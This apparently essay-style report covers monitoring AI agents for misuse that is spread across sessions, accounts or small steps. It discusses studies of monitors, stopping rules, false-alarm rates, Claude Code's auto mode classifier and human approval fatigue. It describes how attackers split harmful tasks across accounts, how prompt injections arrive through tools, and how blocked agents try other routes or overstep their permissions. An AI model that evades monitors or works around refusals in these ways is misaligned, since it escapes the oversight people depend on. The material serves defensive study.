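A tracker that starts again with each session can't add up steps from different sessions. Suppose it uses the spending limit at the start of each session as its fixed reference and allows a rise of 50%. Four raises of 10% stay within that allowance. If this happens in five sessions in a row, the limit goes from $1,000 to about $6,700 without triggering an alarm.

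A company can easily fix this for a spending limit by storing the original figure and the ledger with the limit itself, so it no longer matters who asks for an increase or in which session. The same works for permissions and files, because the company controls whatever is changing.

Information is harder to track because a user keeps it after the session ends, so the service has to decide which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the service can mistakenly split one person's requests into separate histories or merge the requests of strangers. If the disclosure budget is 0.4, a person who uses 0.2 on each of three accounts reaches 0.6 without exceeding any account's budget. Ten strangers who use 0.05 each would exceed the budget if the service mistook them for one person.

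Linking conversations by account is the easiest method, but it requires the service to keep information about people's conversations after they end. Storing only a running total reduces the loss of privacy, but then nobody can review the evidence behind the total. Linking by account also treats a team sharing one account as a single person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that searched for clusters of harmful requests across a user's separate conversations. The monitor helped, but harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts could often still get past it.

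A service that verifies users' identities can link several accounts that belong to one person. But it has to collect identity documents or something similar, which exposes users to more harm if the data leaks and excludes people who can't or won't provide them.

A service can also group similar activity without knowing who is behind it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that clusters activity from many accounts as it happens and sends only the rare suspicious cluster to a language model for closer examination. It detected more distributed misuse, and detected it earlier, than a comparable monitor that read transcripts separately, and it added almost no delay for most traffic. A determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

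Of these methods, clustering affects the privacy of the most people because it compares everyone's activity, including that of people who have done nothing suspicious. It can also group strangers who happen to be doing the same thing, such as students working on the same security exercise. A suspicious cluster is therefore a better reason to look closer than to block every account in it.

Whichever method a service chooses, requests spread over accounts that it cannot link limit any defense that depends on adding them up.

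### What a monitor gains from the full record

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how well monitors perform when no steps are missing. The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work. It covers harmful tasks that a user splits into parts, and prompt injections that reach the agent through a tool. Every attack is complete within one record, so the benchmark doesn't test whether monitors can link steps across accounts.

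Each monitor gives suspicion scores as the record grows. Pramod and colleagues measure whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the first alarm falls within a *harm window*. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. An alarm before the window may interrupt harmless work, and an alarm after the window comes too late to stop the attack.

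The table gives results for four monitors based on Gemma 4 26B, a model from Google, with at most 10% of harmless records flagged.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First alarm in window | Injections caught | First alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current action, without the history | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
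| Relevant quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| The overall intent of the tasks, with the full history | 95.6% | 16.6% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |

The first two monitors both judge the agent's current action, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the history helps. Adding the earlier steps reduced the share of split tasks missed from 21.6% to 5.7%. The monitor that judged overall intent did slightly better on split tasks but could barely distinguish injections from harmless records. In an injection, the user's request is harmless, and the evidence is in what the agent does next. To reveal both kinds of attack, a record therefore has to include the agent's actions.

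The best of these monitors raised its first alarm within the window for only half of the split tasks. Most of its other first alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm may be acceptable if it only alerts a person, but not if it stops the agent.

Pramod and colleagues used the test data to choose the thresholds for the window results. Setting them beforehand lowered the share of first alarms in the window by about 12 percentage points on average for split tasks. One model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results, and language models marked where harm began in the split tasks. In a check of 40 records, two models agreed on the exact message only 67.5% of the time, so some of the timing errors may come from the labels.

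The monitors also had trouble recognizing when an agent had refused. The researchers copied the harmful records and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had first committed to harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A running total should exclude these alarms, just as a budget should count only the changes the agent accepts.

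## False alarms, legitimate change and updating the reference

Legitimate tasks also change over time. Suppose the workshop wins a larger customer, and a supplier offers a discount on orders above $1,500. The agent's spending limit now has to rise, perhaps by as much as a dishonest manager would have wanted. Requests also change as users learn what the agent can do. Someone who asks it for a list of suppliers may discover that it can compare prices, and later that it can place orders.

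Distance from a fixed reference shows how far the state has moved, but not why. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, harmless conversations about historical figures moved further from their starting points than harmful ones that built a profile of one person. A company that treats all drift as steering will therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The Peak + Accumulation formula described earlier caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 conversations:

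- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags about 91 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags about 1,199 of them
- real attacks as a share of all flags = 91 / (91 + 1,199), or about 7%

In the original test, 82% of flags were correct, because attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations instead of 0.1%. Corll considers the false-positive rate low enough for production use, but whether it is depends on what happens after a flag. When attacks make up 0.1% of conversations, a system that blocks every flagged conversation interrupts 13 honest users for each attack it stops. If a person instead spends five minutes reviewing each flag, finding one attack takes more than an hour. For half of the flags to be real at that attack rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

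A flag is still useful evidence. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 7%, which may justify a closer look even when it doesn't justify a refusal. Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Code, its coding agent, which has an auto mode where a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in 90 would be real after the fast filter and about one in six after both.

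Reading earlier turns can also reduce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flags a conversation if any turn looks harmful. The detector flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it read each message separately, and 22% when it also read the user's earlier messages. It also missed slightly fewer attacks when it read the earlier messages. A 22% false alarm rate is still far too high for ordinary use, and the percentages suggest that the test included only about 41 harmless conversations.

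### When to step in

A safeguard also has to refuse before a user has what they need to cause harm. But if it refuses too early, it may stop an honest user who would never have asked for anything harmful.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, treat this as a *stopping problem*, in which a monitor decides at every turn whether to continue or stop. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the assistant's next reply before the user sees it. The best time to stop is the first turn, t*, at which the reply would complete the information needed to cause harm. The score for each conversation depends on when the monitor stops it:

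- If the conversation is harmless, the monitor gains by letting it finish and loses by stopping it.
- If it is an attack, the monitor gains most by stopping at t* and loses by letting that reply through.
- If the monitor stops an attack before t*, it gets partial credit. In the main version this is the turn at which it stopped divided by t*, so stopping at turn 2 when t* is 4 earns half credit.

Early refusals should be penalized because an honest user might have had much the same conversation before t*, even though refusing early does no harm when the user really is an attacker.

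To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal through innocent-looking questions, adapting them to the answers. The harmless conversations used similar technical vocabulary for legitimate purposes. A language model marked t* in each attack, and another model checked that the conversation was sufficient for harm at that turn but not at the one before.

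The table shows results on conversations whose starting requests were not in the monitor's training data. TurnGate and the version trained on whole-conversation labels both use Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations completed | Attacks stopped early | Attacks stopped at t* | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
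| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the replies too | 82.6% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of attacks in time, though it stopped half of these too early by its own standard. It interrupted 16.6% of harmless conversations, a rate that would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where fewer conversations resemble attacks. The version trained on whole-conversation labels missed fewer attacks but interrupted 39% of harmless conversations. This is good evidence that a monitor needs to be trained on when a conversation becomes dangerous as well as whether it does.

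Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor must read the assistant's replies, because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on the answers. The argument is sound, but the results from the two GPT-5.2 monitors don't confirm it. The monitor that read the replies interrupted fewer honest users than the other but missed nearly twice as many attacks. The two monitors also had different instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reading the replies.

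TurnGate performed worse on subjects it hadn't been trained on. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, and 41.2% of chemistry attacks when trained only on cybersecurity. When an attacker could back up and try another route after a refusal, attacks succeeded 26% of the time after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five.

The right moment to stop also depends on what the user already knows, because someone who starts with half of the information will have enough to cause harm before the marked turn. A spending limit is easier to correct because the company can reverse a raise until the agent spends the money, whereas an assistant can't take back information after the user has read it.

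### Conversations that differ only in their ending

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle the moment when an ambiguous conversation becomes clear. Each conversation has three user turns about an image. In the escalating type, the harmful and harmless versions share their first two turns and differ only in the third. For example, a user asks about people standing near a cliff edge, then either asks about safety equipment or reveals an intent to cause an accident. A model should answer the opening questions in both versions and refuse only the harmful final question.

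GPT-5-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 for appropriate caution in the harmful version and for helpfulness in the harmless one. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about what the user wanted. The table shows results for four of the 15 models on escalating conversations.

| Model | Caution | Helpfulness | Harmful intent identified | Harmless intent identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
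| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.77 | 3.04 | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 56% | 94% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most cautious model, but it misjudged the user's intent in 23% of the harmless conversations. Qwen3-VL-32B rarely misjudged harmless users but missed harmful intent in 44% of cases. Most models scored lower for caution when a conversation escalated than when the user stated a harmful goal at the start.

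But caution and helpfulness don't always conflict. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5-mini on both. A low helpfulness score can also come from poor answers, so it doesn't directly measure over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues added five existing defenses to a smaller Qwen model and found that none improved every measure across both types of conversation. One of them, a fixed safety instruction added to the prompt, raised caution in escalation conversations from 2.42 to 3.74 while helpfulness stayed almost the same, at 3.57 compared with 3.59. Its main drawback was that the model became much worse at identifying harmful intent in the other type of conversation.

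### Responses between allowing and stopping

A system that can only allow or stop has to treat a 7% chance of an attack as either nothing or proof. To choose between them, let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Stopping makes sense if:

- p × cost of missing an attack > (1 − p) × cost of stopping an honest user

When p is 7%, stopping is justified only if a missed attack does more than 13 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. That may be true of a large payment, but probably not of a question about prices. Milder responses do less harm to honest users, so they are justified at lower probabilities of an attack.

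| Response | In the spending example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | Ask which order needs the higher limit | One message |
| Require confirmation | Show the total rise since the original limit and ask the manager to confirm it | A few seconds, plus the risk that confirming becomes a habit |
| Send to a person | Keep the present limit until the finance director decides | A delay of hours or days |
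| Stop | Refuse further raises and large payments until somebody has reviewed the record | The work halts |

Asking about the purpose is useful mainly when the agent can check the answer. An honest manager can give an order number, which the agent can look up. If the agent accepts any plausible explanation, asking gives a dishonest user another chance to persuade it.

Auto mode combines several of these responses. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is available. This makes false alarms much less disruptive. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and assuming independent errors, a session with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, so if every alarm ended the session, more than half of sessions that long would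 end early.

A blocked agent may find another way to do the same thing. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described an agent that tried a different approach after several refusals. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. The company should therefore count refused attempts at the same goal together, even if the methods differ, and can add them to a running score.

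### Whether a fixed reference is a bias of its own

A fixed reference may seem like status quo bias built into software, because it protects the first state from change even if that state was a mistake. For example, a company might defend a $1,000 limit only because that was the original limit.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a test for this bias in a debate about enhancing human intelligence. They ask anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would make things worse whether safely lowering it would make things better. Most people reject both changes, which implies that the present level happens to be about right. The LessWrong entry *reversal test* quotes their reasoning. If a quantity could take many values, and only a few are better than those around them, it would be a surprising coincidence for the present value to be one of the few, so anyone who claims that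 it is must give a reason.

Suppose a director at the workshop opposes raising the limit from $1,000 to $1,400. If the director doesn't want to lower it to $600 either, there should be some reason why $1,000 is right. If somebody chose a round number before seeing any orders, the director has no such reason, and the confirmed order for $1,350 of parts is evidence that the limit is too low.

But the same test counts even more strongly against the accepted state. If steering has raised the limit to $9,850, a manager might oppose both a rise to $12,000 and a cut to $8,000. Nobody can explain why $9,850 is right, since the agent accepted each increase only because it was small. Abandoning the fixed reference would therefore leave status quo bias in place, but it would now protect whatever state the last proposer reached.

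A reference can determine when to review a limit without determining what the new limit should be. The company can use $1,000 as its reference without believing that it is the best limit. It only needs to hold a proper review once the limit has moved 50% from the last figure that someone with authority considered as a whole. The reviewer can then work out the limit afresh and settle on $1,400, $2,800 or $600.

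This reply depends on how the company uses the reference. If the agent refuses everything outside the radius and nobody reviews the refusals, the first state does decide the outcome. A review triggered only by drift also can't correct a mistake that nobody proposes to change. For example, if the original reference accidentally allowed the agent to delete supplier records, that permission would add no distance from the reference and so wouldn't trigger a review. The company should review the reference from time to time and make it easy to withdraw permissions.

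There can also be good reasons to favor the original state. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet their test's challenge. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. In the workshop, a limit that is too low delays an order, while one that is too high can lose the company money it never recovers. That justifies favoring the lower figure when the facts are unclear, whichever figure came first.

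### Who may update the reference

When a review finds that the workshop needs $1,400, that amount should become the new reference. Otherwise every later proposal will set off an alarm, and people will learn to ignore the alarms.

The person who approves an update should have the authority to make the original grant and should not be the proposer. The proposer can supply facts, but someone who controls both the proposals and the reference can choose where every later measurement starts. The agent shouldn't approve updates either. Auto mode's default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings. Auto mode also hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach.

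A person using an agent alone both proposes and approves changes to the reference, so the two roles can't be separated. A waiting period may help, because the person then isn't deciding at the moment they want the task finished.

The approver should see the total change since the first reference. "Raise the limit by 10%, from $9,850 to $10,835" sounds routine. "Raise the limit to $10,835, nearly 11 times the $1,000 originally approved" describes the same proposal and invites a different question. The log should record:

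- the old reference, the new one and the first one
- who proposed the update and who approved it
- the reasons, and the facts that the approver checked
- exactly what the approver saw when making the decision

If the reference is easy to update, the problem with stepwise comparison returns, because the approver may compare each new reference only with the previous one. Suppose the agent allows a limit to rise at most 50% above the reference, and an approver routinely makes the current limit the new reference whenever another raise would exceed that cap. Starting from $1,000, four raises of 10% take the limit to $1,464, and the approver updates the reference. After five such updates and four more raises, the limit is $9,850, the same as after 24 raises with no cap.

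To prevent this, the approver can measure each update from the first reference and require stronger justification as the total change grows. The finance director might approve updates up to twice the original limit, and the owner anything beyond that. At each of these points the approver should ask for a fresh derivation. Some legitimate updates will take longer, which is a reason to set the first reference carefully.

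People who use coding agents readily widen standing permissions when it takes little effort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, so many people's permissions no longer offered much protection. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures don't show whether individual users widened their rules gradually. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is running.

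### How carefully people approve requests

Requiring human approval helps only if the person examines the request. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

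Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been more careless than developers working on real projects. Even so, the fall during the session is a warning for any defense that sends one person a long series of small requests.

Other evidence suggests that frequent prompts weaken oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions to run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a company shouldn't treat 25 past approvals as evidence that people want the 26th action. Anthropic's classifier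 made a similar mistake in most of the misses Anthropic examined. It detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action.

People also approve overreach before fatigue is likely to set in. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action individually allowed 40% of the overreaching actions.

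Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were then asked about. This group blocked less overreach overall than the people who were asked to approve every action. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited some participants for this group alone. But it illustrates a weakness of "ask first" as a safeguard, because asking first postpones the decision until people face a specific and often appealing request.

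An approver can therefore be steered just as an agent can. A person who has approved many small raises may judge the next one by comparing it with the last. None of these experiments used a series of requests that each built on the previous one, so they don't measure how strong this effect is.

One remedy is to ask users for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They probably reject some of those plans because they want a different approach, not because they are worried about safety, but the rejections show that people do push back when they see a whole proposal.

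Better information helps too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so volunteers could spot the violation only from the earlier steps.

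Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions. The most complete display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the original restriction verbatim, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
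| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact action and then the original restriction and the history. The further gain from the ledger is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger and the log did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with people approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each.

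Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and each session was short. An approver who sees one bad request in 1,000 will probably be less attentive. The ledger also gives an attacker a new target, because an approver who relies on its summary will be misled if the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is false.
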